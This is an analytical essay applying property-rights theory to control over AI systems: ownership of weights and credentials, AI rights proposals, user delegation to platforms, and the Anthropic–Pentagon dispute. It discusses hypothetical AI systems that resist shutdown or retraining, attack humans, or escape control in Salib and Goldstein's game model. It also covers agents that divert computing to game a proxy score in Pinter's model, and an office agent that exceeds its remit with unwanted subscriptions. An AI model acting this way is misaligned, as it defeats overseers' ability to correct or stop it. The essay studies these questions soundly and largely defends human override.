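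Goldfarb's objection seems strong because knowledge in a file is copied rather than moved. When headquarters' system learns what a manager knows, she still knows it and loses only the advantage of being the one person who does. She could also have a copy of what headquarters knows. Control would then depend more on who owns the things that can't be copied, such as the café's premises.

The AI is never a bargaining party in this analysis. Authority passes from local managers to the people at headquarters, so human authority over AI could be secure while most people had less say over their own work.

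### What the owner of an AI system controls

Running an AI agent requires the model, the computers it runs on, and the passwords and permissions that let it act. *Delegation Rights* treats control over what an agent does through a user's account as a different kind of residual control from owning a factory or a firm.

A company that owned all three would have more complete control over its agent than any employer has over a worker. If its office-supplies agent kept signing up for subscriptions, the company could cancel its access to the ordering account, restore last month's version, retrain it or delete it, whereas the mine's owner could only threaten to keep the manager out of the mine. The company wouldn't have to offer the agent anything, or worry that it would leave for a competitor and take the company's knowledge with it.

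Stopping an agent usually requires control of only one of the three assets, provided nobody else can run a copy with other credentials. Changing how it behaves can require control of more than one. Many deployers rent a model over the internet and hold little except the credentials. They can cut off their own agent, but they cannot retrain the underlying model or keep using it if the developer withdraws it. This dependence exposes them to hold-up by the supplier, much as the power plant was exposed to hold-up by the mine's owner.

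Hart and Moore argue that assets which are useless apart should have one owner, which would favour a single owner for all three. But their argument is about the incentive to invest. If the main concern is stopping a dangerous agent, divided ownership has an advantage, because more than one party can shut the agent down.

### Copies and released weights

The property-rights theory assumes that an asset has only one owner or controlling group at a time. If the chef takes the yacht, the skipper no longer has it. But a thief or a former business partner can copy a model's file while the owner continues to use the original. The owner can change or delete the original, but that doesn't affect the copy. A court order helps only if the court can find whoever has the copy and compel them to comply.

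Developers sometimes deliberately give up exclusive control of a model by publishing its weights for anyone to download. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot recall the weights, and other people can remove the model's safeguards by training it further. If someone later discovers a serious fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make everyone install it.

Open weights also reduce suppliers' power over their customers. A deployer with its own copy of a model can keep running it even if the developer raises its prices or shuts down. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If the gap stays that small, the owner of a leading model can exclude others from its level of capability only briefly. Goldfarb cites competition between models, including open ones, as a reason to doubt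 that AI developers will be able to centralise power. Goldfarb also acknowledges that wide access to capable models helps people who want to use them for cyberattacks or weapons.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that when competitors can imitate an AI capability, value shifts to things that are harder to copy, such as review histories, customers' trust and the authority to sign off on results. A rival that copied a model for drafting engineering reports would still need an engineer whose signature makes the reports acceptable. That need would make human authority easier to preserve in such a business.

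### AI systems without a known owner

Some systems could keep running after everyone has lost track of who owns them. Frank Fagan, in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that collects articles, charges subscribers and makes its own payments. If the record of its owner disappeared, it could carry on as before. An owner might lose a system like this by accident, or hide their ownership to avoid taxes and legal claims.

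Fagan would assign ownership of an untraceable system according to where it runs. A firm should own a system on its private server, much as the law often gives a landowner the bees that live on the land. The firm can also turn off the server. Fagan compares a system on a cloud service to a wild animal roaming free, and would give it to the first person who gains decrypted access. The cloud company would have no special claim, because it only provides the space and doesn't control the system.

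Fagan proposes that governments or charities offer a bounty when capturing a system would cost more than it is worth to the captor. He rejects automatic government ownership because a government would have no control until somebody secured the system, and its ownership claim would discourage others from trying to do so.

In the original theory, ownership gives a person control, but Fagan's rule for the cloud requires a person to take control before becoming the owner. The rule therefore does little to help anyone who cannot find the system or break its encryption. The comparison with a wild animal also has a weakness, because someone who captures an AI system, unlike a hunter who catches an elk, may have only one of several copies.

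### Dependence on a system that is hard to replace

Hart warns that buying a mine achieves little if only its current manager can run it. A company might come to depend as heavily on an AI system, which might then seem to have the same hold-up power as the manager.

If one company controls access to an AI system, the company can charge more for it, so the supplier has the hold-up power. Today's AI systems don't bargain over their work as a manager can.

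Hart and Moore's rule that an indispensable person should own the asset also gives no reason to transfer assets to an AI system, because the rule assumes that everyone has to bargain with that person anyway.

Dependence can still weaken an owner's authority without any bargaining. Suppose a warehouse earns 100 a day with an AI system that plans its deliveries and 40 a day without it, and a replacement takes 30 days to install. Stopping the system costs 60 a day for 30 days, or 1,800. If the owner discovers a fault that will cause 1,000 of damage, it is cheaper to leave the system running. With the same right and the same off switch, the owner would stop the system if a substitute could take over in two days, because stopping would then cost only 120.

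A second copy of the system is a good substitute if a computer fails, but it doesn't help if the fault is in the weights, because every copy has the same fault. In that case, the owner needs an earlier version without the fault, a different model, or people who can do the work. A rival model of similar ability may be available, but the warehouse would still have to connect it to its records and test it.

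People may also lose the ability to take over. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a theoretical model of an economy in which people make less effort to learn as AI advice improves. If their effort responds strongly enough and the advice passes a certain level of accuracy, general human knowledge eventually disappears, even though the AI still gives each person good advice. This suggests that the warehouse's earnings without AI might fall below 40, because the staff who once planned deliveries by hand would leave or forget how.

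Those earnings would matter even more if future AI systems could refuse to work as a way of bargaining. In the debt example, the lender's position improved when the equipment could earn 6 rather than 4 without the entrepreneur. The owner of an AI system would similarly be in a stronger position if the business could still earn a reasonable amount without the system.

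## Whether an AI system should hold control rights of its own

The property-rights theory gives control to the party whose choices outside the contract matter most to joint value, whether or not that party is human. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this rule to AI less literally, interpreting "property rights" as a broader reward. Taken literally, the rule may imply that an AI system should own the assets and have the final say over them as AI systems do more of the work that contracts can't specify, such as designing products or choosing research projects.

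Any argument about whether an AI system should hold control rights should start from why the theory gives anyone ownership of an asset. The fact that AI systems cannot legally own property isn't enough to settle the question, because legislators could change the law.

### Effort that does not depend on ownership

In the earlier numerical example, the first party invests 4 without the asset and 9 with it, although 16 would be best for both parties together. Suppose an AI system takes the first party's place, and its investment is the computing it devotes to the work. If training has made it choose whatever is best for both parties together, it invests 16 whether or not it owns anything. The second party is still a person, who invests more as an owner.

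| First party | Total net gain if the first party owns the asset | Total net gain if the second party owns it |
|---|---|---|
| A person who bargains over the surplus | 15 + 3 = 18 | 12 + 3.75 = 15.75 |
| An AI system that always invests 16 | 16 + 3 = 19 | 16 + 3.75 = 19.75 |

If the AI system replaces the first party, the person should be the owner instead, even though the system's work is still worth far more than theirs. This is because the theory's rule depends on whose investment ownership would change. Human ownership does not weaken the system's incentives here, and it strengthens the person's. If the system also claims no share of the surplus, the person keeps the full return on their own effort and invests 4, for a net gain of 4. This brings the total to 20, the most that the two can achieve.

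### When this reply fails

Training can leave a system with aims of its own. If such a system works on the joint project only to the extent that it can keep the proceeds for those aims, it has the same incentives as the human investor, and the first row of the table applies again. The efficiency argument for AI ownership is therefore strongest when developers have failed to give a system the aims they intended. That failure is a poor reason to trust the system with the asset, which it could also use for its own aims.

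Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a different failure, in which an agent diverts computing to a task that its owner never authorised. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a "proxy score", such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The owner knows this but cannot enforce how the agent uses the computing, or reverse an allocation that the agent has already carried out. The agent chooses the diverted amount b to maximise

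mΠ(A − b) + f(b),

where A is all the computing it has, Π is the firm's profit, f is the proxy score and m is the share of profit that the owner can expect to keep after allowing for a possible economy-wide loss. If that loss has a probability of 10 per cent and would destroy half of output, m is 0.95. Diversion by many agents raises the probability and lowers m, which makes useful work even less attractive to each of them. Wages work in the other direction. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer employees and wages fall, so the remaining useful computing becomes more profitable.

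Pinter finds that an economy of this kind can settle at either low or high diversion. Leading AI models, when asked for plausible figures, gave values that imply low diversion for now, though this is weak evidence about how AI agents behave. Because the agent in Pinter's model already gives full weight to the firm's profit, making it the owner wouldn't reduce diversion and would only remove the person who objects to it.

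Human control can also slow decisions or make them worse. In the table, human ownership is better by 0.75. The AI system's work produces a surplus of 32, so the advantage disappears if waiting for approval, or overruling good decisions, wastes more than about 2.3 per cent of that surplus.

This is a good argument for letting the system make decisions, but a weaker one for giving it a right to make them. Unlike the mine's manager, a system whose effort doesn't depend on ownership doesn't lose motivation when somebody else can overrule it. Its owner can therefore let it act without asking permission and keep the right to step in.

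### What the joint surplus leaves out

The theory adds up both parties' gains, which raises the question of whose welfare should count. In the version of the example where only the first party invests, ownership by that party gives the larger total but leaves the second party 2 worse off. Between people, the buyer makes up for this loss by paying for the asset. If the first party is an AI system with no money, the person gets no compensation, and anyone who counts only human welfare should prefer the arrangement with the smaller total.

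Some philosophers would also count an AI system's welfare. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) cites arguments ranging from Sebo and Long's view that certain systems should receive moral consideration by 2030 to the view that even basic reinforcement-learning agents deserve some. But a being's interests can matter even if it has no control over assets. For example, laws against cruelty protect farm animals without giving them property rights.

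The sum also leaves out third parties. In Pinter's model, investors in AI capacity ignore how much their own agents add to economy-wide risk, so they may buy too much. Human ownership doesn't solve this problem, but it gives courts an owner who can be made to pay for the damage, which an AI system without assets can't do.

Giving an AI system ownership of an asset might also be impossible to undo. If it worked out badly, people would need the system's consent to buy the asset back, or enough force to take it. In the example, ownership by the investor adds 3 to the total, and a 1 per cent chance of a permanent loss of 300 would cancel that gain. A human owner can still hand over the asset later, after learning more about the system.

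### Salib and Goldstein's safety argument

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, defend AI property on different grounds. Writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, they argue that rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage would make people safer. (Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* recommends property and contract rights for the sake of economic growth.)

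Their argument concerns future systems that have goals people don't want, can plan strategically and have "moderate power". Such a system would have some chance of escaping human control but would run serious risks in a conflict. Under current law it would be its developer's property. If it shared 40 per cent of the developer's goals, the developer would have good reason to replace it with one that shared 80 per cent. The system would have reason to resist, and because governments would support the developer, it might try to disable people in general.

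Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human "attack" includes shutting a system down, retraining it or controlling it completely, so the term covers much of what other authors would call an override. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
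| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threats of punishment don't deter the AIs, because they already expect people to shut them down.

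A right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. It could lead to an arrangement in which humans exploit the AIs, humans get 3,500 and AIs get 1,500, and both sides prefer this to war. But the AIs' gain comes directly from humans, so humans would be tempted to withdraw the right later. The arrangement would also fail if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them to leaving them alone, so there would be too little to share.

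Trade creates value for both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it likes. In the model, each completed trade under an enforceable contract gives each side a payoff of 3. An attack ends all trade, but peaceful partners can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that many small contracts can achieve what a single peace treaty cannot, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce the treaty. The AIs also need property rights, so that nobody can take their earnings, and the right to sue people who harm them.

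In the model, a side considering an attack weighs a payoff of 5,000 against the value of the trades still to come, so enough trades must always remain to deter it. Salib and Goldstein accept that the game must have no fixed end, but say that discounting future gains would generally only increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later one is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. An AI that saw a 0.1 per cent chance of being replaced by a newer model at each trade would therefore do better by attacking. The discount could be larger if the trades were worth more.

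Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate.

To stay safe, people must also keep having something to sell to AIs, and whether they do would depend on which resource is scarce. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she is better off paying an accountant $300 and using that time to earn $500. An AI that is short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers even if its own robots were better at the job. But if it is short of energy, which people also need, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it would do better to let people "starve in the dark".

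The cited evidence that trade discourages violence comes from human groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in one experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. None of these groups could copy its members or rapidly increase their abilities, so the findings may not apply to AI.

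### Companies run by AI under human owners

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a more limited arrangement, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which would be a company run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name.

The main purpose is to make somebody answerable when many agents act together. In one imagined case, a user lets an assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' models, and one of the agents routes traffic through a defence contractor's network. Three months later, nobody can establish which agent did it.

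In an A-corp, the owners would give an AI manager a digital key. The manager could issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as spending up to $100, and banks and sellers would check those permissions against a public registry. The law would treat anything done with a valid key as the company's act. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Since agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, Arbel and colleagues expect managers to avoid fines and to give broad permissions only to agents that share their goals.

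People keep the residual control right in this arrangement. Arbel and colleagues note that an owner could take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead pay its AIs "salaries" by letting them use some assets for their own aims. But an owner who can take everything cannot firmly promise not to, and promising independence to the mine's manager raised the same problem. The A-corp therefore protects human control better than independent AI property would, but gives an AI with its own aims less reason to cooperate.

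The owner also needs a practical way to enforce this legal right. A manager with the main key could spend the company's money before the owner noticed, so the owner would need a quick way to cancel the key. Arbel and colleagues count dissolving the company as shutting the AI down, even if a copy of the model survives, because an AI without a company would struggle to buy computing power. Dissolution works only if sellers check the registry, and some would prefer not to. This is one reason Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory.

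### AI wealth and the gradual loss of human influence

In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that this depends largely on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods.

Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems rights increases the danger if it lets a moderately powerful system become so strong that war would do it little harm and it would gain nothing from trade. To prevent this, they would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight or investing in weapons and political influence. Systems might also have to record how they use computing and share copies of their weights. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the system gain power, even if it had not yet caused harm. Salib and Goldstein would also develop ways to shut down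 dangerous systems, and they point out that even an unreliable off switch makes it riskier for a system to attack.

The argument that rights would, at worst, delay a conflict relies on a model in which conflict is almost certain without rights. The main disagreement is over whether that is true. If people could have kept control of a system anyway, giving it wealth creates a new danger.

People could also lose control without any attack. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this "gradual disempowerment", and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes their description of people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such scenarios, summarises this one as AI replacing people in work and economic decisions, AI-generated material changing culture, and the state becoming an effective bureaucracy in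 which citizens have no real part.

*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, compares this future with countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxing their citizens' work and so have less reason to serve them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that governments may not need people to fight wars either. Norway is an exception to the oil pattern, since it earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil.

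Arbel and colleagues reply that someone will receive the profits from automation, and that without A-corps it may be a few AI companies. This is a strong point, because ordinary workers can lose their bargaining power even if no AI system owns anything. They also say that governments could tax A-corps and that voters could keep AI out of critical sectors. This is less convincing because it assumes that governments will still respond to voters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) warns that as institutions rely less on people, people become less able to keep those institutions in line with human values.

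*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people could keep formal authority while losing effective influence, and treats the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to reverse it. People routinely delegate decisions while remaining able to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. It therefore matters whether a proposed AI right would remove a way for people to regain control.

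### Rights that leave room for an override

| Right for an AI system | Compatible with a human right to override? |
|---|---|
| Making contracts | Yes, if stopping the system leads at most to a claim for money |
| Holding money and ordinary property | Yes, if people can freeze it |
| Owning its own weights, computers or passwords | No |
| Suing strangers who damage its property | Yes |
| Refusing shutdown or retraining | No |
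| Improving or copying itself without permission | No |
| Keeping its activities private | No, if people need the information to intervene |
| Voting or paying for political campaigns | Doubtful, because it could help to change the rules on overrides |

Salib and Goldstein would also withhold rights to self-improvement, reproduction and comprehensive privacy, and they take no firm position on political rights. An AI system should not own its weights or the computers it runs on, because ownership, as Hart and Moore define it, is the power to exclude others. A system that owned its computers could lawfully keep out the people who wanted to stop it. It could rent computing time without gaining that power.

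Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to sue people who intentionally destroy them, which could include a developer who deletes one. This is where their proposal conflicts most sharply with human residual control. They accept that people would override AI rights after something like a failed takeover, and think this is morally less serious than overriding human rights. But an exception for emergencies is much narrower than a residual control right, whose holder can stop a system for any reason the contract doesn't rule out.

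One compromise would let people stop a system for any reason but not take what it had earned. A developer could shut the system down, store its weights and hold its money in trust, perhaps for a purpose the system had chosen. The developer would then have no reason to shut it down to take its earnings. The compromise would offer less to a system whose aims required it to keep running.

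## Which people hold the final say: developers, users, platforms and governments

Even if people keep the right to override an AI system, they may disagree about who should have it. Several parties can affect what an AI agent does when its instructions don't cover a situation. Suppose an employee asks the office-supplies agent for paper, and the agent finds the yearly subscription on an online marketplace.

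| Party | Means of control | What it could do about the subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and usage policy | Train the model to ask before it makes a lasting commitment |
| Deployer (the company) | Configuration | Remove the agent's permission to accept recurring charges |
| User (the employee) | Instructions | Tell the agent to buy one box and nothing else |
| Platform (the marketplace) | Access | Block purchases made by software |
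| State | Law | Forbid subscriptions that a person hasn't confirmed |

Any one of these parties can usually prevent the purchase, but none of them can guarantee it. If the deployer allows subscriptions but the marketplace blocks software, the company gets no subscription. Several people can therefore share a right to stop an agent without conflict. A right to make the agent continue is harder to share, because everyone else has to give up their veto.

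Even if nobody has thought about subscriptions, the agent will accept or decline the offer, largely according to how the developer trained it. The developer therefore fills gaps for many customers without knowing anything about their paper supplies. This dependence on the developer's training resembles Park's "stacked delegation".

The state can change everyone else's rights. It can act on a developer directly, as the US government did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. But laws take a long time to pass, and officials rarely know when an agent is about to make a particular purchase.

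### Users against platforms

In *Delegation Rights*, Yukun Zhang and Kemu Xu apply the property-rights theory to conflicts between users and platforms. Someone with a shopping account is allowed to search, compare and buy by hand. Zhang and Xu ask whether she may have an AI agent use her account to do the same if the platform objects.

Some writers call a user's authority to let an AI agent use her platform account a delegation right. She can withdraw the delegation at any time, and the agent acts in her name and may do only what she could do herself. The right concerns how she uses an account she already has, so it doesn't let the agent copy the platform's data in bulk or get round its security.

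Two disputes motivate the work. The first is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. A shopping agent that compares prices and summarises reviews saves its user a lot of time, but it may also distort the platform's advertising figures, add load to its servers and weaken its fraud checks. The second is between WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, and Doubao, an AI assistant. An agent in a messaging account handles messages from people who never agreed to its presence and may not know whether a person or a machine wrote the reply. Zhang and Xu treat the disputes as examples of two kinds of platform and take no view on their legal merits.

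### The model

The three parties are the user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform. The agent doesn't bargain, so the theory's assumptions about bargaining fit better here than when the AI takes the place of the mine's manager.

Each party first makes an investment that no contract can specify. The user invests u in setting up tasks, describing her preferences and checking the results. The provider invests g in adapting the agent to this platform and making it safe. The platform invests p in log-in security, fraud prevention and reliable servers. With Zhang and Xu's baseline figures, the three together create a value of

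V = 10 × u^0.2 × g^0.3 × p^0.25.

Each investment is worth more when the others are larger. The investments cost 0.5u², 0.6g² and 0.4p².

The agent can also cause harm, such as leaked data or fraud, and much of this harm falls on the platform and on other people. Its expected cost is

K = 0.15/(1 + 2g),

which falls as the provider invests more. The three parties bargain over V − K and divide it by the averaging method that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig used for the cafés.

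Let T be the total, and let UA, UP and AP be what each pair could obtain without the third party. The shares are then

user: (2T + UA + UP − 2AP)/6

provider: (2T + UA + AP − 2UP)/6

platform: (2T + UP + AP − 2UA)/6.

UP is the value of using the account by hand. AP is the value of services, such as a built-in assistant, that the provider and the platform could offer together without this user's preparation. UA is the value of running the agent in the account without the platform's cooperation. Only UA depends directly on who has the control right, because a platform that has the right to block the agent reduces it to zero.

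Suppose T is 60, UP is 24 and AP is 12, and the user and provider could obtain 12 without the platform if the law protected delegation.

| | User's share | Provider's share | Platform's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control (UA = 0) | 20 | 14 | 26 |
| User control (UA = 12) | 22 | 16 | 22 |

In this example, the platform gains 4 from having a veto, even though it never uses it. The user and the provider can foresee this hold-up, so they invest less under platform control.

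User control doesn't solve the problem of harm, because harm reduces the provider's share only by reducing the total, of which the provider gets a third. If spending 1 more on safety would prevent 2 of harm, the provider would get back only about 0.67 and wouldn't spend it, although the three parties together would gain 1. The provider's real incentive may be even weaker, because the formula divides all the harm among the three bargaining parties, while some of it would fall on people who appear in a user's message history and have no say.

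The case for platform control is weaker in this model than it first appears. The provider gets the same third of any safety benefit whoever has the control right, and in the baseline simulation expected harm is slightly lower under user control because the provider invests more. To map where platform control does better, Zhang and Xu assume a higher starting risk and that only 15 per cent of the provider's investment goes into security under user control. Platform control then does better in about 46 per cent of the cases. A provider might well neglect security once nobody could shut it out, but Zhang and Xu assume this rather than derive it from the bargaining.

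### Certified delegation

Zhang and Xu prefer to make the control right conditional. The user has the right if the agent's expected harm is below a published limit, and the platform then can't refuse the agent merely because it is software. Above the limit, the platform can block the agent. With the formula for K, a limit of 0.05 would require the provider to invest at least 1.

Certification is worth a sixth of UA to the provider, or 2 in the example, so the provider won't seek it if meeting the standard costs more than that. In the simulations, the best standard requires more investment than the provider would choose for itself. Zhang and Xu suggest lower access fees, reduced liability or subsidies to make up the difference.

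| | Provider's investment | Welfare lost compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.89 | None |
| Platform control | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User control | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Certified delegation | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Zhang and Xu say they chose the parameter values in these simulations to illustrate how the model works, not to estimate the effects of any real dispute. The published figures are also inconsistent. In the ideal case, for instance, they report output of 12.39 and investments that cost about 5.9 by their own formulas, which would leave welfare of roughly 6.5, but they report 10.90. The simulations are therefore useful mainly for the direction of their results.

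Even the direction of the result depends partly on a simplification. The provider's single investment, g, makes the agent both more capable and safer, so a safety standard also forces the provider to make the agent more capable. In a version of the model scaled to a shopping market worth $50 billion a year, certification produces a productive gain of $3.73 billion and a direct gain from lower risk of only $0.05 billion. A real provider could meet a standard by keeping better logs, without improving the agent at all. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that the model can't separate the two effects.

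The idea of a conditional right doesn't depend on these numbers. Such a right would let a platform exclude an agent that ignores its user's withdrawal of permission, but not one that merely competes with the platform's own assistant. Zhang and Xu would apply stricter standards to payments than to price comparisons. They would also let a platform suspend a certified agent in an emergency if the platform recorded its reasons.

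Somebody would also have to run the certification. Platforms know their own systems best but could use safety as an excuse to exclude rivals, while a government body might be too slow. Zhang and Xu think independent auditors under public oversight become more attractive where the platform competes with agent providers. The auditors would then gain some residual control, since they would decide how the standard applies to new cases.

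### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Users and platforms can disagree about which of them may give an AI agent access to the platform. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the Defense Department) disputed whether a customer could insist on uses that the developer opposed.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court record. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

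Anthropic's two limits look more like specific rights than residual ones, because they name particular uses and leave other lawful uses to the customer. But it can be unclear whether a named exception applies. For example, a system that chooses targets and fires unless a person objects within ten seconds might or might not count as autonomous warfare. Whoever decides such cases has a residual control right, even if the contract seems to give the other side nearly all the control.

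An Anthropic executive had already questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had expressed concerns to Palantir, a defence software company, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding.

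Signing the "any lawful use" clause wouldn't have removed Anthropic's influence over Claude. According to the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic also builds restrictions into the model. Some block particular tasks, such as making biological weapons, and others come from training Claude to follow a written set of general principles. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from carrying out requests from government users. The clause would have given the Pentagon a legal right to use the model as it wished, but Claude could still have refused tasks it was trained to refuse.

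### The designation and the two court cases

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant "supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic pointed out that the department had also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

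The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and set it aside on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it the process that the Constitution required before the designation. Immediately after the designation, the government had kept seeking a contract and told Anthropic that the two sides were very close. It was also still discussing the use of a newer Anthropic model, Mythos. Lin thought this conduct was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

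The other designation came under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and only the D.C. Circuit could review it. On 25 September that court upheld it by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which includes the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. He held that the definition doesn't require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes his statement that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

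Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or remote off switch for the Pentagon's copy of Claude. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version's behaviour through training, and that the department could not keep using old versions "trapped in amber". It also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break without examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. On free speech, the majority disagreed with Lin's view of the government's motives, although it was reviewing a separate designation. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

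The majority was right that a developer keeps a kind of control that no usage clause can remove, but every developer has it, because every developer trains its models and decides what they should refuse. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Katsas and Rao had also suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be sufficient grounds for the label. The AI of all Anthropic's competitors is unpredictable too. Anthropic differed from them mainly in its refusal to sign and the argument over the operation abroad.

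In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and enforced them honestly. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

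On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for basing key parts of its reading on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In November the case was still open and the September ruling was in force.

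### Who should decide about unlisted military uses

The government's first argument is about reliability. According to Lawfare, a legal news site, the government is concerned that undisclosed restrictions reflecting a company's private morality could endanger soldiers and civilians. A commander who has planned an operation around a model can't wait while the supplier decides whether the operation is acceptable.

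In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier taking on essential military work and then reserving control over lawful uses of its product. On this view, legislators and courts set the limits on military force, and officials who answer to them should decide whatever the law leaves open.

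Anthropic's case rests partly on what Claude can safely do. Lin's March order, published online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, records the company's position that Claude isn't ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The developer has trained and tested the model, so it may know about weaknesses that a customer would discover only when something went wrong. A use can also be lawful simply because legislators haven't yet considered it.

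The property-rights theory partly supports the government. If the Pentagon builds its systems around Claude, it makes a relationship-specific investment and exposes itself to hold-up, even if Anthropic wants a concession on principle rather than a higher price. But the theory leaves out third parties. The people whom an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake, or whom a surveillance programme might watch, take no part in the bargaining, and neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic bears the full consequences of harming them. The people whose messages a WeChat agent reads are likewise left out of the bargaining.

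Anthropic has the better claim to decide in advance what its model isn't fit to do, while the Pentagon has the better claim to interpret those limits once an operation is under way. A contract could list a few prohibited uses, let the government interpret them, and have an independent body review those interpretations afterwards. Anthropic might fear that the government would interpret the prohibitions too loosely for them to restrict anything, and the Pentagon has asked that there be no prohibitions beyond those in law.

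If the Pentagon and Anthropic can't agree, the Pentagon has a strong case for buying from someone else. Its case for the designation is weaker, because the designation also restricts other companies that work for the Pentagon. The majority answered that Claude could create the same risk when a contractor used it in the Pentagon's systems. That is plausible for a contractor that runs weapons software, but much less plausible for one that uses Claude to check invoices.

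Congress could also write Anthropic's two limits into law. "Any lawful use" would then exclude the uses they prohibit, and the decision would belong to elected legislators rather than to a company or a department.

### A standard clause for government purchases

The US General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has proposed a standard contract clause to settle who holds the final say. Its March 2026 draft included an irrevocable licence for the government to use a supplier's AI system for any lawful purpose. The agency revised the draft in June.

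An irrevocable licence addresses one form of hold-up. Once an agency has reorganised its work around a system, the supplier can't lawfully threaten to withdraw permission in order to get better terms or prevent a use it dislikes. The licence would also change the supplier's initial decision, because a company that expected to regret some future use couldn't rely on withdrawing permission later. It would have to refuse the contract or charge more for the risk.

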